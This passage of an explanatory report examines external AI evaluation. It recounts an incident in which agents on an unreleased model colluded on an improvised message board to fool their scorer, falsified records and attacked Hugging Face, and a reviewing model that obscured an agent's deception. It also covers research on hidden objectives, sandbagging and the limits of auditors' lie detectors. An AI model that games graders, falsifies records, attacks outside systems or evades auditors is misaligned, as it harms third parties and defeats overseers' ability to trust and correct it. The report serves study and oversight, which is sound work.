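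The investigators couldn't query the main model. They estimated that about 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI calls HPIM, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted HPIM after the incident, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. Without access to HPIM, the investigators couldn't test whether it would behave differently in a different situation. They had to rely on records of what it had done and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers.

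OpenAI provided these records in stages. It had planned a single two-day visit, and the investigators had about 80 transcripts when they began. OpenAI gave them about 200 more before they left, but they wrote in their first draft that they still couldn't draw confident conclusions. They offered either to wait for broader data or to proceed and describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option, which was faster, and invited them back to ask questions about the data they already had.

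During the second visit, the investigators checked how complete the transcripts were. They took a random sample of the messages that agents had sent one another and searched for the agent that had written each one. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much larger set of transcripts for a third visit. In that set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them, and estimated that they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

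The investigators had no right to any of this material. They could, however, write in a draft that the evidence was incomplete, and twice OpenAI responded by inviting them back. This gives an evaluator some influence when a company wants a credible report, but probably very little when it would prefer no report.

The investigators' main finding was that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way, and they worked together on ways to fool the program that would score them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Agents had falsified records in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them in small tests. The investigators found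 a handful of agents that briefly considered alerting a human, but none that did.

The greatest weakness in these findings is that an AI model did most of the analysis. Most transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read in the time they had, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case its summary obscured an agent's malicious and deceptive actions. The investigators checked some of its work by hand but could not rule out that it had misled them. Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* asked whether the team could have used another company's model. The report doesn't say. Using one would have meant giving OpenAI's private transcripts to a competitor, unless the team had run an open-weight model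 on OpenAI's computers.

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. The private version of the report had over 100 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. It also removed details of how HPIM was trained and used. The report states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

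OpenAI also commented on the drafts in four rounds between 2 and 24 August, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

The terms drew strong criticism. The Office of Representative Casar wrote to OpenAI that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access" was no substitute for releasing information to the public. One LessWrong commenter argued that nobody should call the report independent, and wanted investigators to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American air crash. Others replied that OpenAI had let the team return twice and that the result was much better than having only the company's account.

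The investigators did their own analysis and published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, but OpenAI determined what they could analyse. Their work also doesn't verify OpenAI's report, which they did not see before publication. OpenAI says it engaged other advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

### What the laboratory decides, and its reasons

In both cases OpenAI decided whether and when outsiders could investigate, which model they could use, how much they could see and what they could publish. METR could ask for more or refuse to take part, but it couldn't insist. The Frontier Model Forum's report explains why laboratories want this control, and its reasons justify some of these decisions better than others.

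The Frontier Model Forum says that developers decide whether to involve outsiders, and choose the timing and depth most likely to produce useful results. It argues that few organisations can do this work well, that the quality of their methods varies, and that results are hard to compare because there are no technical standards. The three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol illustrate that last problem. But the lack of standards also affects a laboratory's internal tests, and a laboratory isn't a neutral judge of who is qualified to examine it. The lack of standards therefore seems a better argument for developing common ones than for letting the laboratory choose its evaluator.

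Security is the main reason for restricting evaluators' access to the model and the data. The Forum recommends giving evaluators only the information they need, and only after they have shown that they can protect it. One evaluator, METR (2026), disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense, and that in May others tried and failed to reach its internal data. METR believes that no sensitive information was exposed, but it regarded both incidents as near misses.

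But security doesn't explain all the restrictions in the Hugging Face case. The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises, as embedded evaluators do, and OpenAI trusted them with over a thousand unredacted transcripts. Letting them also assess its safeguards would have added some risk of a leak, but OpenAI probably had more to lose in time and embarrassment. Time was a legitimate concern, because OpenAI was still running its own investigation of the incident. That could justify postponing some questions, but OpenAI did not commit in the agreement to letting outsiders answer them later.

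Confidentiality is also a good reason for a laboratory to read a draft. The Forum wants to protect training data, model weights and other commercial secrets, and METR agrees that developers may reasonably check for them. OpenAI had the power to block conclusions about risk in the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, but protecting secrets doesn't require that power. A contract could list the kinds of technical detail that the laboratory may remove and leave the conclusions to the evaluator.

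Laboratories sometimes accept public criticism. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that these risks were very low, and METR was able to publish that conclusion even though it was based partly on confidential material from Anthropic. Readers can't tell from such cases how often laboratories have kept criticism private. They can learn from a statement like the one at the front of the Hugging Face report whether the evaluators think something important is missing, but only if the evaluation is published.

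## How much access, data and compute does an audit need?

Evaluators usually want deeper access than laboratories will give them, and laboratories cite trade secrets when they refuse. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested whether more data or computing power could make up for an auditor's limited access. The answer differed for each of the three kinds of audit they simulated.

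### Trading access for data and compute

The method replaces the human auditor with a probe, which is a small neural network that learns to do the auditor's job. The probe receives whatever the auditor could see of the model under examination and gives a verdict, such as whether an answer is a lie. Goyal and colleagues vary three resources:

- Access is how far into the model the probe can see. At the lowest level it sees only the model's answer. The next level adds the probabilities or scores behind the answer. Further levels add the activations of the model's hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input.
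- Data is the number of queries or conversations available to the probe.
- Compute is the size of the probe, measured in parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns).

For each combination of access, data and compute, they train the probe 64 times with different random choices and measure how well it does on new cases. They then connect the combinations that do equally well, as a contour line on a map connects points of equal height. Suppose a probe that sees only answers needs 1,000 queries to reach a certain accuracy, while one that also sees a hidden layer needs 100. Both are on the same contour, so an auditor who is refused the hidden layer could ask for 900 more queries instead. If no number of queries is enough to reach that accuracy, more data can't make up for the missing access.

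One audit measured fairness. A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, for example loan applicants into "approve" and "refuse", and its fairness gap between two groups is:

gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of many sizes on artificial data, then used the probe to estimate each gap from between 4 and 100 queries.

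In another audit, which used 1,500 small classifiers, the probe had to distinguish manipulated answers from honest ones. To manipulate an answer, a dishonest developer receives the auditor's query but reports the classifier's answer to a different query. The developer chooses one that closely resembles the original but gets the opposite answer with equal confidence.

The last audit looked for lies by four open-weight language models with 24, 27, 70 and 72 billion parameters. A user asked each model whether a statement was true, and the model had separate instructions either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie only if the model answered incorrectly when told to deceive and correctly when told to be truthful. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

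The table shows how much each resource helped. The fairness score is the average error in the estimated gap, so lower is better. The other two audits use AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a random dishonest answer a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Audit | More access | More data | A larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
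| Fairness gap | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | Error falls by 0.04–0.10, if the probe is large enough | Error falls by 0.02–0.10 |
| Manipulated answers | AUROC rises by about 0.19 in total | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Lies | AUROC rises by 0.13 with one hidden layer, then by 0.01 or less per layer | AUROC rises by 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | AUROC rises by 0.035 at most |

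Access made little difference to the fairness audit because the gap is a property of the classifier's outputs. An auditor who collects enough outputs can measure the gap.

In the manipulation audit, the result depended on access. A probe given only the classifier's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or how many queries it had. The false answers were real answers to other queries, so they looked normal. Access to the layer nearest the input helped, probably because that layer retains information about which query the classifier actually received. But even with every layer, the average score was only about 0.69. As with Wirecard, the auditor depends on evidence that the client supplies. A developer could forge activations too, though Goyal and colleagues argue that this would be harder than changing a single answer.

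In the lie-detection audit, more data could make up for much of the missing access. With 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers, the probe scored 0.90 on average, just below the 0.92 it reached with 100 conversations and one hidden layer. With 3,000 conversations and one hidden layer, it scored 0.98. The value of access also depended on the model. With only the text, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule based on tests of Gemma might give auditors too little access to Mistral.

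Those scores are for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. The researchers also tried the probes on models that falsely denied knowing something, changed their answers when a user seemed dangerous, or claimed the opposite of their usual description of themselves. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on these. For changed answers it was about 0.5, no better than guessing. Beyond about 560 conversations, more data tended to make the probes slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar lies, and more access did the same for some kinds of lie. The probes may have learned to recognise a model following an instruction to lie, rather than lies in general. This is the most worrying result for real audits, because an auditor is unlikely to have labelled examples of the deception they are looking for.

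The study has other limits. Every audit was a simulation, none involved a frontier model, and the classifiers took only five numbers as input. The largest probe had about 200,000 parameters, and better-designed probes might do more with the same resources. "Compute" here means the size of the probe, not the processing power needed to run the audited model. The access scale stops at activations, so the study doesn't measure the value of training data, internal documents or permission to fine-tune a model. Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and laboratories could negotiate over access, data and compute, offering more data where access is too sensitive. Their results support this for audits of a model's outputs, but much less for audits that look for deception.

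### Finding what a model hides

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes an experiment in which teams tried to find an objective that a language model had been trained to hide. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, and the team limited to an API did not. This is direct evidence that deep access can matter. But the successful team had both weights and training data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more, and one hidden objective is a small sample.

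Researchers later gave the same task to AI agents. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and inspect the model's internals found the objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. It often stuck to an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%, which took more compute but no extra access.

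Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, compared tools on many more models. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent questioned each model and was allowed up to ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0% by using a second AI model to write many different texts for the target to continue.

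White-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones. On the models easiest to audit, five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On harder models, they often made no difference or lowered it. One tool altered the target model's activations to make it more honest, and the success rate across all the models fell to 22.3%.

These results don't contradict the 2025 experiment, because none of the tools gave the agent the training data. The agent also used Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model, and often failed to draw the right conclusion from useful evidence, so a better investigator might gain more from the same internals. The results also don't show that an ordinary API is enough, because the three best tools all prompted the model in ways that a normal chat window doesn't allow, and a laboratory would still have to permit them. Several of the researchers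 work at Anthropic, which has an interest in how much access auditors need, but the team released its models and methods so others can check the findings.

Auditors with deep access can still fail badly when someone has designed a model to fool them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that the UK's AI Security Institute ran with FAR.AI and Anthropic. Sandbagging means hiding a capability during a test. A red team prepared five models, two of which did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits that might attract suspicion, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers and could examine the models' activations. It missed one sandbagger and accused all three harmless models, so it classified only one of the five correctly.

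The blue team then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training on a single correct answer to a test question brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers. But training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

This makes permission to fine-tune very valuable to an evaluator who mainly wants to know what a model can do. The evaluator can measure the restored ability without deciding whether the model was hiding it. But Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities may be easier to restore in password-locked models than in models that sandbag for reasons of their own. They tested only ten models, including five from a trial round, and had a single blue team.

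### The four AI Assurance Levels

A company whose model passes every test can still have serious safety problems. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing conclusions about a whole company from one part of it. An auditor might examine the public version of a model while staff use a riskier one internally, or test a system just before the developer adds a new tool. A company might also protect its public product well but its stored weights badly. The AI Assurance Levels describe how far an audit rules out such errors and deliberate deception.

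| Level | Time and access | What an auditor can find | What an auditor can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions, some documents | Dangerous skills that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps between policies and documents | Skills that need sophisticated elicitation; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
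| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; grey-box access, internal records, interviews across the company | Careless safety work; selective reporting of results; policies that staff don't follow | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; white-box access to all models, training data, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
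| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; full access, inspections of sites and hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as "the peak of current practices", and only some very recent assessments had reached it. Auditors at this level have to accept most of what a company tells them. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which used API access and a questionnaire, still closely fits AAL-1.

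At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. It repeats some of the company's own tests, checks that the model it is examining is the one customers use, and compares written policies with records of actual decisions. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had some of this access, but only briefly and on a narrow set of questions. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect intellectual property.

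They judged AAL-3 "very difficult" at best because some of the necessary technology isn't ready. To rule out a secret training run, an auditor has to know how a company used its computing hardware, from records the company can't easily falsify. The auditor also needs automatic monitoring of models and extensive research into how they work internally, where the *AuditBench* results suggest tools are still weak. Organisationally, the auditor would need authority to examine any decision and interview any relevant employee, and funding from someone other than the company.

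An AAL-4 audit would have to convince even a government that expected the company to cheat. Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying arms control treaties and suggest that it might one day support an agreement between the United States and China. Auditors would make unannounced visits, take some chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Several teams would work independently in case one of them was compromised. The paper called AAL-4 infeasible in January 2026. It suggested that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, though both dates were very uncertain.

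The levels are useful for comparing audits, but they rest on expert judgement and practice in other industries. Nobody has measured how many more problems an AAL-2 audit finds than an AAL-1 audit. AAL-2 auditors are also expected to use a model's internals to help investigate sandbagging, which the blue team tried and mostly failed to do.

### Testing a model without revealing the questions

Confidentiality is a problem for evaluators as well as laboratories. An evaluator that sends questions through an API reveals them to the developer, which might train a later model on them, even by accident. A developer that hands over the weights could lose its most valuable property. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports no known case of an outside evaluator receiving a frontier model's unprotected weights so that it could keep a benchmark secret.

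The double-blind pilot that AVERI and Google ran in August 2026 tried to protect both sides. It used a secure enclave, a computing environment whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The intended process has five steps:

1. One side starts the enclave on a cloud computer, and the chip produces a signed digital fingerprint of the software inside.
2. Both sides check that the fingerprint matches the software they expect.
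3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator sends in the encrypted questions and any scoring code.
4. The two sides review each other's code. Either can hide sensitive parts, but a program checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever they have chosen, and shuts down.

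AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with questions that no model had processed before. They came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons, and covered dangers such as cyberattacks, self-harm and biological weapons. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the responses. OpenMined, which makes the software that coordinated the tests, had helped Anthropic and the UK institute try the idea in 2024, but only with a public model and public questions.

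The pilot still required some trust in Google. Rebuilding the model entirely from open-source components would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that it could neither inspect nor check against the approved list. An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the cloud provider, but here Google was both the cloud provider and the developer of the model under test, and its own services signed and verified the fingerprint. The arrangement protects well against accidental leaks, but a developer determined to cheat would have more opportunities than the five steps suggest.

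The model was also an easy one to start with, because it was small enough to run on a single chip and, as MINT Research notes, had been generally available since July 2025. Google received a confidential report and nobody published a safety score, so the public learned only about the method. Trask and colleagues say that larger models will need encrypted connections across many machines. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, expect the method to matter most for sensitive tests, such as tests of hacking skill or tests run by governments.

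A double-blind test addresses only part of the confidentiality objection. In the pilot, AVERI worked with questions and answers, as in a black-box evaluation. The pilot didn't try it, but in principle an evaluator's code could also analyse activations inside the enclave and release only a summary. That might give evaluators access to the hidden layer that helped so much in the lie-detection audit.

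An enclave is also little help with interviews or the minutes of safety meetings, which an AAL-2 audit would need. For this kind of evidence, Brundage and colleagues suggest using a "clean team", as companies already do in mergers. This small group reads confidential material but stays out of decisions in which that knowledge would create a conflict. Enclaves also require people to negotiate legal agreements and review code. Trask and colleagues report that this work is now the main obstacle, and put the loss of computing speed below 5%.

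## Why do evaluators mostly follow the laboratories?

Even an evaluator with excellent tools usually starts work after a laboratory has made the most important decisions about a model. This is partly because the laboratory controls the model and partly because good tests take a long time to build.

### The laboratory's timetable

An evaluator can't measure a model that doesn't exist yet. It can prepare tests in advance, even for dangers that no current model poses, but it often can't tell whether a hard test works until it has run the test on a capable model. When METR (2026) revised its main collection of tasks in January, it removed 15 tasks and updated 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. Forecasts give some warning of what future models will be able to do, but they can't identify a particular model's faults.

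Once a model exists, outside evaluators still need the laboratory's agreement to test it. "You have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios for its July 2026 article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Chan attributes short testing periods, limited access and expensive benchmarks to this dependence. His explanation is convincing for time and access, which the laboratory controls directly, but less so for benchmarks, because a difficult test would be expensive to build even if the law guaranteed access.

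Some testers told Axios that they used to get weeks with a model before its release and now get days. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. Axios relied on testers' accounts and gave no industry-wide figures, so it is hard to know how typical these cases are.

METR's standard measurement takes at least one to two weeks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a few days is too short. Staff first set up the model and its scaffold, then run the model six times on each task. The roughly 1,000 runs should take a day, but software often breaks and some tasks need repairs. Several people then review the runs that look like cheating. More staff and better software could speed this up, and METR is working on that.

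Evaluators still struggle to keep up after a model is released, because another soon follows. METR has limited capacity, so it skips some releases altogether. Its tracker has listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time-horizon estimate.

### Dangers named in safety policies

A laboratory's safety policy usually sets thresholds, which are levels of capability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. Evaluators have a good reason to test for these capabilities, because a result near a threshold should change what the company does. If the policy doesn't cover a danger, a worrying result has no agreed consequence.

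Anthropic's policy, for example, has a threshold for AI that speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that its models hadn't reached this point, and it invited METR to examine the claim, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors). Over 11 weeks, METR interviewed the people building the models and saw internal test scores and information about how Anthropic trains its AI, which almost nobody outside the company had seen. The question was important, but it came from a threshold and a claim that Anthropic had written.

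Laboratories' policies have also influenced when evaluators test. In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that many policies focused on testing before release, as had past work by UK AISI, Apollo Research and METR itself. That approach suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who use them. A powerful model can endanger the public before it is released, because thieves could steal its weights, employees could misuse it, or it could act against its developers' wishes during training.

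### Models at work before release

The attack on Hugging Face was an example of this earlier danger, since most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. Axios reported that Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wrote that external deployment was "no longer the important barrier for harm". Some evaluators now want outsiders to test models during training.

Internal models can also change estimates of how fast AI is progressing. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's investigation at Anthropic found that the company's benchmark scores had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Much of the acceleration came from unreleased models, three of which had finished training between July and October 2026.

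An outsider would have found this hard to see. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had kept its old pace, apart from a jump with Claude Mythos. METR, one of the best-informed outside evaluators, hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so its picture of the company was mistaken until the company gave it access.

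The new picture still depends on Anthropic. The scores come from its version of an index developed by Epoch AI, and they cover work that is easy to measure. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Rodriguez explains that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important point.

After trying the approach at four companies, METR concluded in its June 2026 progress report that assessing a whole company at regular intervals was much more promising for risks from misaligned AI than assessing one model at its release. Regular assessments would make evaluators less dependent on release dates, but would still need the company's consent.

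### Incidents and scarce staff

An accident can force an evaluator to change its plans. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR helped to investigate OpenAI's agents and also had to check whether agents in its own tests had attacked anyone. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan had found no evidence that they had. A month later its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony about the incident to the US Senate, according to METR's list of updates.

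This work was valuable, and an ordinary test before release could not have replaced it. But METR has only about 25 technical staff, and the people who investigate an incident are often the ones who could design new tests. METR hasn't published an account of what it postponed. Its founder, Barnes, did write in a statement quoted in *The situation we are in* (Haggstrom, 2026) that METR was generally struggling to build benchmarks fast enough, respond to developers' safety claims and run all the assessments that companies and governments requested.

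### Why tests go out of date so quickly

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs a collection of tasks that includes some the model can do and some it can't. If the model succeeds at nearly all of them, METR can't tell how good it is.

In January 2026 METR increased the collection from 170 tasks to 228, and more than doubled the number that would take a person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. This made the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 more precise, lowering the upper end of the confidence interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

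The improvement didn't last. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". In March METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and could only say that its horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. On 8 May, little more than three months after the larger collection came into use, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

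Building longer tasks is slow because somebody has to find out how long people take to complete them. METR normally pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, so their time is expensive. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the eight-hour group and used estimates for the rest.

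Suppose METR wanted 30 tasks that each take a month, or 160 working hours, with three successful human attempts at each. That would take 14,400 hours, about seven years of full-time work for one person, and failed attempts would add to the total. METR could hire many people to work in parallel, but it would still wait at least a month for the results. If horizons kept doubling every 89 days, the rate METR measured for 2024 onwards, the best models' horizon would grow by about a quarter during that month.

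Estimating the times is cheaper but makes the results less certain. In March, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for errors in the human times might lower the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. But in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so METR's trend seems more reliable than its estimate for any one model. However, ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also affect the trend.

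METR can save effort by choosing long tasks that a computer can check. In MirrorCode, a benchmark it made with Epoch AI, agents must recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Current agents can already complete some of these tasks that would take a person weeks. But such tasks are a poor test of judgement, strategy or anything else without a clear right answer.

In November 2026 METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so the 16-hour limit applies to the older collection. In one new test, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. AI already helps laboratories build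 stronger models, but it can't yet do the most difficult part of an evaluator's work, which is bad news for evaluators who hope it will help them keep up.

Security tests have also become expensive, because many models now score highly on routine hacking tests. EquiStamp, a commercial evaluator, was therefore asked for a "hard mode" version of a popular benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody had published. Chris Canal, EquiStamp's head, told Axios that he would have to buy information about such flaws, called zero-days, for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Twenty of them would cost $1–2 million. The test would also lose value whenever someone published one of the flaws, because later models could look it up.

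One AI company told Canal not to worry, because its model could search the open internet for new flaws itself. That would save money, but systems on the open internet belong to other people, and a hacking test that reaches them can become a real attack, as happened with Hugging Face.

### A measure that laboratories adopted

Evaluators don't always follow the laboratories. METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which compared models going back to 2019 and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months. METR chose a question about the whole field, rather than responding to a single release, and invented a way to answer it.

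Others quickly took up the measure. OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for higher scores, according to *How do you measure an AI boom?*, The Indian Express' April 2026 profile of METR. Epoch AI publishes the results in *METR Time Horizons* alongside other benchmarks. Even Witkin, who criticises the chart in *Against the METR graph*, describes it as a bellwether and notes that forecasters at the AI Futures Project called it the best available benchmark for predicting very capable AI.

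Laboratories have also begun to describe their progress in similar terms. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts internal research tasks by how long they would take a person. Its agents' estimated success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI may have chosen this format because of METR's work, although sorting tasks by human time is a fairly natural idea.

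OpenAI's figures also suggest that METR's measure can mislead. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the figures show far less ability on real research than METR's famous chart implies. OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, while METR had put Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more in March. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is rough. METR has warned that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a professional's whole day of work. Witkin thinks the problem is more fundamental, because METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. These are good reasons to doubt that the horizon predicts what AI will do at work, but they don't make the measure less influential.

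The time horizon is therefore a counter-example, within limits. It changed how laboratories, investors and journalists measure progress. There is much less evidence that it changed which safety problems laboratories study. Competition for a high score may also encourage laboratories to build more capable models faster, and METR needs a laboratory's model for every new point on the chart.

### A policy idea that laboratories could rewrite

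Responsible scaling policies are the other main counter-example. METR described them publicly in September 2023, and by February 2025 it could list published safety policies from eight companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

The original idea was that a company would test for dangerous capabilities as its models improved, and would stop if its safeguards couldn't make the next step safe. The promise to stop made the tests matter, because an evaluator's result could in principle have delayed a model.

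Anthropic weakened this promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It dropped the pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. One argument for this change is that if a careful company stops and its rivals continue, the rivals may take the lead. But Anthropic, which had published the first such policy, could remove the policy's central commitment by itself, and METR had no power to prevent it.

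The rewrite also gave outsiders more to examine, because the new policy relies on regular Risk Reports. METR's 11-week investigation grew out of one of them. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the results and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. An outsider could therefore use the policy to challenge the company in public. Anthropic plans to be monitoring all its internal AI development and to have made its models harder to steal by the time it reaches that threshold. If these measures are late, METR can report the failure but can't order a delay.

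### The case against evaluation

Some campaigners who want governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, think that evaluators do more harm than good. They argue that evaluation depends on laws that would stop a company from building or releasing a dangerous model. Without such laws, a company can read an alarming report and carry on. They also argue that evaluation attracts money and talented people that could have helped get such laws passed.

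They also object that evaluation reverses the burden of proof. Experts disagree about whether advanced AI could cause human extinction, so the critics think a developer should have to show that its work is safe before continuing. Evaluators instead let development continue until somebody demonstrates a danger. An accurate finding that today's model can't cause a catastrophe may even make the public complacent about the next one.

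The campaigners' remaining complaint is about evaluators' independence. Laboratories control access, evaluators advertise their partnerships with them, and staff move between the two. People with the same friends and career prospects may overlook the same problems. The campaigners also say that evaluators avoid talking about extinction in public, and that outsiders take this as a sign that the situation isn't urgent.

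The best reply to the argument about laws is that evaluation makes them easier to pass, because legislators can more readily require a test that somebody has already developed and knows how to run. The European Union, California and New York, among other places, now have laws on frontier AI. This does not show that evaluators were necessary for those laws, or that campaigners would have achieved less with the same money. But the claim that evaluation and regulation compete for resources also lacks evidence, and the two can clearly support each other.

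The campaigners' account of the burden of proof fits capability tests better than reviews of a company's safety argument. When METR concluded in May 2026 that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim of very low risk from automated research, METR didn't have to prove that the risk was high, because it expected Anthropic to justify the claim. Evaluators have also been open about the limits of their tests. METR wrote in 2025 that testing before release was probably necessary but couldn't ensure safety by itself. Still, Anthropic was free to continue after METR's criticism, so the campaigners are right that only a law could make the burden of proof binding.

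The complaint about silence no longer applies to METR. In the statement Haggstrom quotes, Barnes wrote that developers were probably on track to build AI that could cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, perhaps within a few years. She added that experts were "*not* on top of it" and that a reasonable civilisation would go much more slowly.

METR refuses fees from laboratories and promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove, but this only partly answers concerns about its independence. Hiring from laboratories is hard to avoid, since few other people know how these models work. Disclosure helps readers judge a report, but it doesn't help an evaluator who fears losing access. The campaigners are right that the laboratories hold the power, but they go too far when they treat evaluators as the laboratories' subordinates, given how critical some of METR's published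 findings have been.

### What more money would change

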